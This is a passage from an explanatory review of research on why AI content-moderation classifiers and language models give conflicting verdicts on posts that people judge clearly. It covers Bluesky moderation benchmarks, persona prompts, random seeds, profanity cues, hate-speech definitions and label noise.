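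The audit doesn't show that equally good models conflict, though. One of the eight datasets covers only hate speech against immigrants and women, so a classifier trained on it should ignore many comments that the others flag. The researchers also had no labels for the three million comments, so they couldn't check whether the classifiers were about equally accurate on them.

About 20 recruited raters, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents, judged each of 2,310 comments. In the main sample of 1,110 comments, a third had at most one flag from the classifiers, a third had four or five, and a third had eight or nine. Agreement between the classifiers' majority verdict and the human majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.098.

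The sampling explains part of this, because the classifiers split five to four on a third of the comments. But if they had agreed with people on the other two thirds and matched them only by chance on this third, kappa would have been about 0.67. Kappa was lower, so people must often have rejected verdicts that at least eight of the nine classifiers shared.

People didn't agree much with each other either. The majority verdicts of the three political groups agreed with kappas between 0.28 and 0.43.

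One comment, a dismissive remark about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender Olympic champion, comes close to being a clear item. All three groups of raters found it offensive, and the classifiers did not. But each group's verdict was only the view of its majority. If the 20 raters were split into groups of seven, seven and six, four offended people in each group would have been enough, so as many as eight of the 20 could have found the remark inoffensive.

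### Sentences written to be hateful

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) also does without human labels, using 958,500 hostile sentences built from a template. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hateful phrase. Most then ended with a call for hostility or harm. The groups ranged from races and religions to anti-vaxxers and animal rights activists.

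Seven systems scored every sentence from 0 to 1. Three were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google (Perspective API). The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, were language models prompted to give a rating. Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For attacks on "woke people", they ranged from 0.417 to 0.943.

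| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The verdicts of OpenAI's service don't necessarily conflict with those of other systems, even though it looks like the most lenient system in one column of the table and the second strictest in the other. Every system in the table scored attacks on Christians higher than attacks on "woke people", and two systems that ranked all the sentences identically could still produce these averages if one used more of the scale.

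The systems' scores are on different scales. Fasching and Lelkes explain that the moderation services return their confidence that a text contains prohibited speech, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the service is guessing half the time. The language models gave a rating because the prompt asked for one. A platform would need a different threshold for each system. Six of the seven systems also returned yes-or-no verdicts, which are a better basis for counting conflicts.

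Fasching and Lelkes also generated 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral control sentences, which are needed to interpret the averages. Mistral's service gave hostile sentences very high and uniform scores, which could mean that it recognises hate speech reliably or that it gives a high score to almost anything that mentions a social group. Only its scores on harmless sentences about the same groups can show which explanation is right.

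The researchers designed all these sentences to be clear, but annotators' votes didn't establish that they are, and some probably aren't. Many platforms forbid attacks on people for their race or religion but allow harsh words about political opinions, so a system that gives a low score to an insult aimed at "woke people" may be applying its rules correctly. Readers would surely disagree about the controls that combine a friendly statement with a slur, which the researchers included to see how systems handle slurs in harmless contexts.

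The items in the dataset that can most safely be treated as clear are neutral sentences that use a group's ordinary name and hostile sentences that call for violence against a group nearly every policy protects. The systems' scores varied least on roughly the second kind, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for attacks based on sexual orientation and 0.23 for race, compared with 0.31 for attacks on interest groups or on people with a certain level of education. These figures mix differences between systems with differences between sentences, so they are only weak evidence that systems agree more where the rules are settled.

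### Bluesky posts that both annotators called safe

Majumdar and colleagues used a real policy and 4,000 real Bluesky posts, many with images, in their benchmark, ModerationBench. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion.

| Set of 1,000 posts | How the researchers chose them | Posts on which the two annotators disagreed | Unsafe in the end |
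|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 31 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Bluesky had labelled them | 163 | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but similar to moderated posts | 120 | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0 | 0% |

Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.813, much higher than in most toxicity datasets. They had labelled 100 posts as a pilot, discussed their disagreements and written a shared codebook, so the annotation was prescriptive. We can reproduce the published kappa by counting the 314 disagreements as disagreements about whether a post was safe or unsafe, so the annotators appear to have agreed on that question for the other 3,686 posts.

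Two matching votes are weak evidence about a single post, since by the earlier formula they are compatible with a dissent rate of up to 78%. But when two annotators agree on all 1,000 posts, that is good evidence that the posts as a set are clear, at least to people using the same codebook. The safe posts are therefore among the best clear items available for comparing systems.

The researchers gave the full Bluesky policy to two open models, Gemma 4 (Google) and Qwen3.5 (Alibaba), and to two models available only through their makers' services, Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) and GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI). None of the four flagged any safe posts. Some other models did, including Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, which their developers had trained specially for safety work.

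| Model | Policy | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra | Bluesky's | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 4.5% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 7.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 15.3% |

The first four models flagged nothing, so they disagreed with every flag from another model. Gemma 4 and Shieldstral, for example, disagreed on 7.3% of posts that both annotators had called safe. Among all eight models with Bluesky's policy, at least two disagreed with each other on between 7% and 15% of these posts, depending on how much the models' flags overlapped.

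These conflicts are mostly between better and worse models, so they aren't predictive multiplicity in the strict sense. Llama Guard 4 did worse on all four sets than Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta made it from. A developer who tested both on Bluesky posts would have good reason to choose the general model, but one who assumed a specialised safety model must be better at moderation would not learn that the general model did better.

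The four main models agreed perfectly, but the posts were easy to judge. They came from news outlets, universities, government bodies and similar accounts, and the researchers had removed any that Bluesky had labelled. A joke between friends that contains a swearword would be a harder test. The agreement also depended somewhat on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the detailed rules with examples of past decisions, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 0.9% of the safe posts, while Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still flagged none.

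### Bluesky posts that people called harmful

We can also use the published figures to set limits on how often models conflicted about clearly harmful posts. In their final labels, the annotators marked about 837 of the moderated posts as unsafe. They had disagreed on at most 163 of these, so both had called at least 674 unsafe.

Gemma 4 missed about 3% of the 837 unsafe posts and Qwen3.5 missed about 4%, or roughly 58 misses in total. The two models disagreed on at most about 9% of the clearly harmful posts, assuming that every miss was on a clearly harmful post and that they never missed the same one. The true rate is probably much lower, because models tend to miss the same posts and to miss disputed posts more often than clear ones.

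With Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of the unsafe posts and Gemma 4 caught 97%, so Llama Guard 4 must have missed at least 300 that Gemma 4 caught. The annotators disagreed on at most 163 of those. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 138 posts that both annotators had called unsafe, about a fifth of all such posts.

Across all the moderated posts, Majumdar and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. This measures agreement on which of eleven labels to apply, such as "threat", "porn" or no moderation. With so many labels, AC1 subtracts little for chance, so the two models must have chosen different labels for about 20% to 22% of the posts. Often both models marked a post for moderation but under different labels. For instance, Qwen3.5 tended to label images "porn" that Gemma 4 labeled "sexual".

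The models disagreed much less on the simpler question of whether a post was safe. Gemma 4 left about 7% of the moderated posts unflagged and Qwen3.5 about 9%, so they can have disagreed on at most about 15%. The two annotators disagreed about the safety of 16% of these posts, so the models were about as consistent with each other as the annotators were, and probably more so.

Many of the models' disagreements also seem to be on posts where people are unsure. Two of the researchers judged whether Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, both or neither had made the better decision on the posts the models had labelled differently. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). Where Gemma 4 had called a post rude and Qwen3.5 had called it safe, they agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. This question is harder than whether a post is safe, but the researchers should still have agreed more often if most of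 these posts had been clear, because one model would have been plainly wrong.

### Ordinary posts and stable verdicts

Harmful posts are rare in ordinary traffic, and clearly harmful ones are even rarer. The annotators disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts but finally labeled only 27 of them unsafe. The models' published results seem to be based on only 24 unsafe random posts, since the reported shares that each model caught all fit that total. Of those 24, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 16 and GPT-5.6 Terra caught 14. A difference of two posts is too small to show that either model catches more harm than the other.

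Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differed more in the posts they flagged incorrectly. Only 55% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's flags and 31% of GPT-5.6 Terra's were correct, which implies about 29 and 45 flags respectively. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore flagged at least 16 posts that Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. Those are only 1.6% of all the posts but more than a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's flags, and the second figure matters more to users whose posts are removed.

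Majumdar and colleagues describe each model's verdicts as largely stable. When they gave the models four versions of the policy, from bare label descriptions to the full text, Gemma 4 kept the same verdict on 95% of the random posts and Qwen3.5 on 96%. But most random posts are harmless under any version. Gemma 4 changed its verdict on about 50 posts, more than the 38 or so it flagged with the full policy. Some of those changes are what the operator wants, since the longer versions contain exceptions that the shorter ones lack.

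The researchers also asked the models to justify their labels on the moderated posts by quoting the policy exactly. The policy contains 177 rules, and Gemma 4 never cited about half of them. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency (rank correlation 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

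Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models interpret the same policy differently rather than disagreeing at random. Recurring disagreements, such as "sexual" versus "porn", support that view. The citations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model was asked for quotations only after it had chosen a label. A model that has just labeled a post "porn" will naturally quote the definition of porn, whatever led it to that label.

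Refusals caused a few more differences. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused to process up to 0.7% of the moderated posts, while the open models never refused. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these results may be better or worse than what a platform would get today.

### Assigned personalities and politics

A prompt can assign a language model an identity, called a persona, as well as rules to apply. Some researchers use personas to make a model's labels more varied, hoping to imitate a diverse group of annotators.

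Yuan and colleagues assigned four small open models the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that they acknowledge has limited scientific validity. They then asked the models to say whether each text was hate speech, answering only yes or no. One test used 365 posts that were labelled hate speech in all five countries participating in CREHate, a cross-cultural dataset.

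This is close to a direct test on clear items, and the models did badly. Ministral-8B often answered "no" to 70% or more of the posts. Falcon3-Mamba-7B usually did so for 30% to 50%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for substantially fewer. Ministral-8B and Falcon3-Mamba-7B therefore typically disagreed on at least 20% of the posts, because their rates of "no" answers differed by at least 20 percentage points.

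That result should be discounted somewhat. Annotators within a country may have disagreed about that country's label. The prompt didn't define hate speech, and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The models' error rates also differed so much that a developer could easily have told them apart.

Personas could also make a single model give conflicting answers. On a different dataset, of tweets that people had labelled either hateful or merely offensive, Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to 63% of tweets depending on whether it had the "ENFP" or the "ESFP" personality, which differ in one letter. As an ESFP, the model's internal scores favoured "yes" for every tweet, so the 63% is the share to which it answered "no" as an ENFP. The ESFP persona therefore stopped the model from working as a classifier, which the accuracy figures would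 show.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people. They had each model answer a political questionnaire as each person, then kept 100 extreme personas from each corner of the resulting political map. The models then used these 400 personas to classify 10,000 statements as hate speech or not.

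Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy, which for Qwen2.5-32B was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. But at least one persona disagreed with the others on 41% to 48% of the statements, depending on the model. As with reseeded classifiers, that figure is high partly because there were so many personas. The published kappas imply that two random personas disagreed on only about 5% to 7% of the statements.

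Disagreement was much greater on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. All were labeled "hateful", though the researchers didn't select them for unanimity. At least one persona dissented on 84% to 96% of them. With Llama-3.1-70B, two personas from different corners of the political map disagreed on about 30% of the posts.

When given a political persona, the larger models flagged a higher share of attacks on that persona's own side. As a left-wing persona, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70% of attacks on liberals and 63% of attacks on right-wingers. As a right-wing persona, it flagged 51% and 76%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B didn't show this pattern, and its left-wing personas flagged more attacks regardless of the target.

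GPT-3.5, an earlier model, barely changed its answers when given similar instructions. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked it to answer as a member of one political group and predict whether a comment would offend a member of another. Its answers for the six pairings agreed with each other at kappas of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas the corresponding human predictions agreed at 0.2 to 0.6. Depending on the model, varying the persona may therefore produce less variety than is found among people, or more.

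Few platforms would prompt their moderation model to act as a committed partisan, so the persona experiments are mainly evidence that an instruction can change which posts a model flags without changing its accuracy. They don't show how often this happens on clear items.

Language models also disagree with each other as annotators when they aren't given a persona. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had two versions of GPT-4o and three Qwen models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, including pairs from the same company.

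This evidence is indirect because the texts were chatbot responses instead of posts and the researchers didn't select the ones people agreed on. The dataset also came without detailed guidelines on what counts as safe, so two careful people might well disagree about whether a general description of how a gun works is unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models disagree less than people do on tasks like this, so the 10% to 20% doesn't show that the models were unusually inconsistent.

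### The same model, run again

Some apparent disagreement between language models comes from individual models giving inconsistent answers. Operators use a setting called temperature to control how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces changes of verdict but doesn't eliminate them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which two OpenAI models repeatedly judged the general quality of answers to 29 questions, rather than moderating content. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 13.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% of the time at 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Verdicts probably still flip at 0 because a provider's computers process requests in changing batches, which introduces tiny rounding differences that can tip a close decision.

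*BELLS-O* (2026), which evaluates systems that screen users' questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers, repeated most of its content-moderation tests five times, mostly at a temperature of 0. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs never exceeded 0.74 percentage points.

But accuracy can stay stable while many verdicts change, because verdicts that become wrong are offset by others that become right. Suppose a system decided 400 of the 1,400 prompts in one of these tests by coin toss. The number of those it got right would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, which is 0.0071 of all the prompts. That is within the reported limit, yet two runs would give different verdicts on about 200 prompts, or 14%. Real systems are presumably much steadier, but only a count of changed verdicts could confirm it.

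Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, counted changes for individual texts, but tested whether models would refuse harmful requests rather than whether they would flag posts. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model classified every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on which model answered.

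At a temperature of 0, the classification still changed across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of the requests. Some of those changes came from the model that did the classifying. These figures count any change across several runs, so, like arbitrariness, they rise with the number of runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the usual classification 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.

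Classifications were unstable mostly for requests where the rules are uncertain. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% got the same classification in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and the self-harm group is small, but the contrast suggests that models change their decisions between runs much less often when the case is clear.

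## Why models split on content that people find clear

When models split on a post that annotators judged unanimously, at least one model has made an error that another avoided. Models can disagree with annotators for several reasons, some of which tend to produce errors that models share rather than splits.

### Many rules fit the same training posts

Suppose every training post containing "kill you" is a real threat. A model could learn that the phrase is always toxic, or that it is toxic unless the grievance is trivial. Both rules classify every training post correctly, and they will rarely differ on test posts from the same source. But they give different labels to "I'll kill you if you ate the last biscuit", which hardly any reader would take for a threat. Many rules fit the training data, and the random seed helps determine which one the model learns. Researchers call this problem underspecification.

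Real classifiers seldom learn such simple rules. They combine many small pieces of evidence, and the biscuit post contains evidence for both verdicts, so its score may be close to the threshold. People find the post obvious because they know how friends joke, but the score depends on what the model learned from its training posts. With a threshold of 0.5, one run might score the post at 0.48 and leave it up, while another scores it at 0.53 and removes it.

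Retraining a model with a different random seed can change many of its answers but barely change its accuracy, because new mistakes and corrections largely cancel out. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured this effect outside moderation, on the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. Two BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers to about 8% of the items, while their accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points. Also changing the seed of BERT's original training added about two percentage points of disagreement. The original training therefore partly determines which rule a model learns, before a moderation team fine-tunes it.

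The original seed also matters for hate speech detection. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), results varied with the seed on every dataset except ToxiGen. But the models that Gomez and colleagues trained with different seeds often disagreed on ToxiGen, so models can have similar overall results and still classify individual texts differently.

Models should vary more on unfamiliar kinds of post, where the training data do less to determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a way to test this. Researchers retrain a model with different random seeds, check that its ordinary test performance stays the same, then compare the versions on harder tests. If the versions get worse by different amounts, the training data did not fully determine the rule, whereas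 an equal drop means the new material is simply different from the training data.

*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) reports results for hate-speech detectors trained with four seeds each. On the dataset it was trained for, one detector had an average macro-F1 (a score that gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight) of 0.844, with a standard deviation of 0.0035 between seeds. On a different dataset of implicit hate, its average fell to 0.606 and the standard deviation rose to 0.0243, about seven times as much. The spread grew in seven of eight such transfers, though only slightly in two of them, and four seeds give only a rough estimate of it.

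More training data should rule out some of the competing rules. Across the tasks Zhou and colleagues tested, predictions tended to be more consistent when training sets were larger, but the correlation was only 0.41. *Your fairness may vary* found that extra data sometimes kept making toxicity classifiers fairer after their accuracy had stopped improving. That fits underspecification, since new examples can narrow the choice between equally accurate rules.

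Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the data allows only one verdict. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) points out that some classical methods always reach the same best solution, so reseeding them changes nothing. Yet Marx and colleagues found equally accurate linear classifiers that gave conflicting predictions. Models that give the same verdicts can also assign very different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two classifiers that make the same yes-or-no predictions but score one item at 9.3% and 40%. Lowering the threshold to 30% would make them disagree on that item.

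Underspecification mainly predicts idiosyncratic error, because different runs learn different rules. It can also produce shared error if training nearly always leads to the simpler rule, such as treating "kill you" as toxic. A developer could test for underspecification by adding a few dozen labelled joke threats to the training data and retraining with the same seeds. If the models then agree about new joke threats, the gap in the data was probably the cause. Checking only for scores close to the threshold would miss some unstable verdicts. Banerjee and colleagues note that a prediction is more likely to stay the same across models if it is far from the threshold and also remains stable under small changes to the input.

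### Swearwords and other surface cues

Swearwords are more common in toxic posts than in harmless ones, so a model can do well by treating them as evidence of toxicity. But this leads it to misclassify posts in which friends swear at each other or someone expresses contempt politely.

In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues measured this reliance by editing sentences from HateCheck, the test set whose labels trained annotators had checked. They tested Perspective API, four open language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's specialised moderation model. The models had to classify each sentence as hateful or not, regardless of profanity.

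| Edit | Original sentences | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out the profanity | Hateful, profane | Fell for every system, especially Perspective |
| Blank out the profanity | Harmless, profane | Rose sharply, often to nearly 100% |
| Replace it with a tag saying "profanity" | Hateful, profane | Fell much less, and rose slightly for some models |
| Add a swearword at the end | Hateful, not profane | Hardly changed for the language models |
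| Add a swearword at the end | Harmless, not profane | Fell a lot |

The best evidence comes from harmless sentences, such as a complaint that the train is late again, with a swearword before "train". That complaint isn't hateful with or without the swearword, yet removing profanity corrected many verdicts on such sentences.

The results for hateful sentences are harder to interpret. If the only hateful part of a sentence is a slur, blanking it out removes the hate, and a model is right to change its verdict. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in some cases. Adding profanity can also change how a sentence reads. The researchers used general swearwords aimed at nobody, but a curse after a sentence about refugees might sound contemptuous to some readers.

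Surface cues misled every system in the same direction, so they predict a good deal of shared error. They cause splits when models give a cue different weights. For example, suppose two models both score a harmless sentence at 0.2, and adding a swearword raises one score to 0.4 and the other to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, only the second model flags the sentence.

The models did differ in how much weight they gave to profanity in the experiment. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy when Ye and colleagues added swearwords to harmless sentences. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this loss for the larger models but often increased it for the smaller ones. Ye and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3 as the most robust system, but in their charts of accuracy change it ranks near the middle of ten set-ups, both when they blanked out profanity in hateful sentences and when they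 added it to harmless ones.

A direct test would be to take posts that people find clear but models disagree on, remove the cue suspected of causing the disagreement, and see whether the models then agree. New annotators would need to label the edited posts, in case the edits had changed their meaning.

Weakness on implicit hostility is a less certain cause of splits. Gomez and colleagues suggest that arbitrary verdicts may be more common when toxicity is implicit, because their models conflicted often on Social Bias Frames. But ToxiGen is also mostly implicit, and both groups of models conflicted least on it. Implicit hostility may not split models if they all miss the same veiled insults. Missing context may not split them either, because if annotators saw the conversation around a post and the models didn't, every model lacks the same information.

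### Different definitions of hate speech

Some models split because they apply different rules. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) explains that legal definitions of hate speech often focus on incitement to violence or crime, while other definitions include milder hostility. A post claiming that dogs are smarter than immigrants breaks a rule against contempt but perhaps not a rule against incitement, so two models could disagree about it even if both apply their definitions correctly. Fine-tuned classifiers can pick up such differences without anyone writing them down, because they learn the definition behind their training labels.

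Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis, separated errors that depend on the definition from errors that don't. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, classified 3,728 sentences from an extended version of HateCheck under seven definitions. These included definitions based on Meta's and Reddit's policies and on the Croatian criminal code. Qwen's results were as follows:

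| Qwen's verdicts | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right under all seven definitions | 2,748 | 73.7% |
| Wrong under some definitions | 752 | 20.2% |
| Wrong under all seven definitions | 228 | 6.1% |

The definition therefore changed Qwen's verdict on a fifth of the sentences. We shouldn't count all of these changes as mistakes, because Dragomir used the same correct labels for every definition. A model that followed the Croatian definition, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred, could be marked wrong for leaving up an insult. Qwen was wrong on 193 sentences under that definition alone.

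The 228 persistent errors are more clearly failures of the model. In 135 of them, the sentence quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it, for example by saying that it is hurtful to call women scum. Llama was wrong under every definition on 355 sentences, and 195 of those also quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it. Some of the definitions explicitly exempted criticism of hate speech, so a better definition would probably not have fixed these errors. The models seem to have reacted to the hateful words and missed how the speaker used them.

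One model can get a sentence wrong under every definition without the other doing the same. Llama had 355 of these persistent errors and Qwen had 228, so at least 127 of the sentences that Llama always got wrong were ones Qwen got right at least once. On each of those sentences, the two models disagreed under at least one definition that both were using.

Sharing a definition can even drive models apart. Under the Croatian definition, Llama became readier to flag posts and Qwen became more reluctant.

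| Definition | Model | Harmless sentences flagged (of 1,165) | Hateful sentences missed (of 2,563) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Reddit's policy | Llama | 368 | 143 |
| Based on Reddit's policy | Qwen | 330 | 89 |
| Based on Croatian law | Llama | 544 | 53 |
| Based on Croatian law | Qwen | 249 | 469 |

Under the Croatian definition, the models must have disagreed on at least 711 sentences (19%), of which 295 were harmless and 416 were hateful. Under the Reddit definition, the minimum is 92 sentences (2.5%). Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a platform using a current model.

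If two models disagree because they define prohibited content differently, each will keep departing from the consensus label on its own particular kinds of post, even with a new random seed. Researchers can test for this cause by swapping the models' definitions and checking whether their verdicts swap too.

Girón and colleagues propose a method that could make the test more precise. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is derogatory, and a simple decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. If two systems gave the same answers but reached different verdicts, they would be applying different rules. If their answers differed, they would be interpreting the post differently, and a shared definition might not help.

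### Labels that hide doubt

Mistaken labels make it harder to tell good models from worse ones. Suppose a share *ρ* of the labels is flipped at random. Then

measured error = *ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*) × true error

If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model with a true error of 10% appears to have an error of 26%, and one with a true error of 15% appears to have 29%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to three. Under a four-point margin, the second model now counts as equally accurate, and its extra mistakes are counted as conflicts between competing models.

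Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proved that random label errors make a model's measured error more variable. They also found that models that perform about equally well tend to differ more in their predictions as label noise increases. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Their work mainly concerns simple models and data in tables, so it suggests that the same could happen in text classifiers but doesn't establish it.

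Majority voting removes some random mistakes but also hides annotators' real doubt. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether keeping that doubt would help, using HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained one BERT model on majority labels and another on the share of votes for each label ("soft labels"). A third had a separate output, or head, for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs.

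| Training method | Accuracy on clear posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy at the hateful/offensive boundary | Average confidence when wrong at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotator heads | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 0.50 |

Neither alternative solved the problem where annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators had highlighted the words they based their decisions on, and in 58% of pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half. They had apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently, so careless reading doesn't seem to explain the splits.

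Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, in how annotators are asked to label posts. That is sensible for boundary posts, but 60% accuracy on them is less poor than it seems. Each had a two-to-one vote, so an annotator picked at random from the three would match the majority only 67% of the time. Averaging also partly explains the third model's lower confidence, because disagreement between heads lowers the highest probability.

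In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" votes, so they become clear posts when the two labels are merged, as in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues.

The first column shows that all the models misclassified roughly a fifth of the posts on which annotators were unanimous, and that soft labels made almost no difference. If hidden doubt were the main cause of these errors, soft labels should have helped more. But three votes are a crude measure of doubt, and soft labels did improve predictions for Wulczyn and colleagues, who had at least ten annotators per comment.

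Random label errors should make models err on different posts, because more rules then fit the training data about equally well. Consistent label errors, such as those from annotators who all misread a dialect, should make models err on the same posts, because every training run learns the same mistake. To measure the effect of disputed labels, researchers could train two groups of models that differ only in random seed within each group, one on unanimous posts only and the other on an equally large mixture of unanimous and disputed posts. If disputed labels cause splits on clear posts, models in the second group should disagree with each other more often on new clear posts.

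### Whether larger models split less

In theory, greater model capacity (roughly, the number of weights) could either increase or reduce disagreement. Black and colleagues argued that more flexible models can fit more intricate decision boundaries and so have more ways to differ. But larger models also tend to be more accurate, and models that make fewer errors have fewer opportunities to disagree.

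Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network with 5.3 million weights to one with 19.5 million on five kinds of medical image, using 50 versions of each with different random seeds. On eye scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate. The share of images on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 9.9 points for the eye scans and 12.8 for the ultrasounds. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and the share with full agreement each changed by less than a point. The researchers conclude that greater capacity reduces disagreement among versions when it improves accuracy.

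That conclusion rests on two datasets, and the ultrasound test set had only 156 images. The smaller network's accuracy on ultrasounds also varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points compared with 1.4. Some of its extra conflicts probably came from poor training runs.

The closest evidence from language doesn't show the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues compared five sizes of BERT on the sentence task. The largest was about 10 points more accurate than the smallest, yet disagreement between models fine-tuned with different seeds rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. When the pretraining seed differed too, disagreement fell only from 10.7% to 10.1%. Most of the accuracy gain must therefore have come from fixing errors that the smallest models shared across seeds. The largest model was also worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the items, although some of those had doubtful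 labels.

Larger models may be more consistent with one another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Common words converged more reliably than rare ones. Many slurs and coded insults are rare, so larger models may improve consistency less in moderation than in other tasks.

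Greater agreement between models wouldn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this by how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. That figure is always 100% for yes-or-no moderation verdicts, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Researchers would instead have to check whether models are wrong on the same posts more often than expected from their accuracy alone.

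The medical result therefore may not carry over to moderation, but researchers could test whether it does. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists families of public language models, including Pythia and DataDecide, whose members differ only in their seed. Researchers could fine-tune small and large models from such families on the same posts, then count shared and idiosyncratic errors on clear items. If larger models made fewer idiosyncratic errors but just as many shared ones, their verdicts would depend less on the seed, but the number of posts misjudged under every seed would not fall.

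## How to test whether a model can stand in for human annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers and companies increasingly have language models do some of the labelling. Moderation models make mistakes on clear posts, but people make mistakes too. Whether a model is good enough to replace human annotators depends on how its labels will be used.

The most common use of a model in place of annotators is to reproduce the majority label, for example to train or evaluate a classifier. The obvious test is accuracy on posts that people have already labelled, but this figure means little without a human benchmark. Suppose three annotators label 100 posts. They agree on 85, and each is the lone dissenter on five of the other 15. A model that contradicts them on seven of the unanimous posts and matches the majority on 12 of the disputed ones is 90% accurate. Each annotator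 matches the majority on 95% of the posts, although this comparison favours the annotators because their own votes help to form the majority.

A model can also serve as one more annotator on a panel of people. It then has to agree with the other annotators about as well as another person would.

Some researchers want a model to predict how opinion is divided, such as the share of people who would find a joke offensive. If people split seven to three, a model that always gives the majority's verdict fails at this, even though it matches the majority label. To test for this ability, researchers have to compare the predicted share with the real share on each post, which takes many annotators because small panels are often unanimous by chance.

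### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

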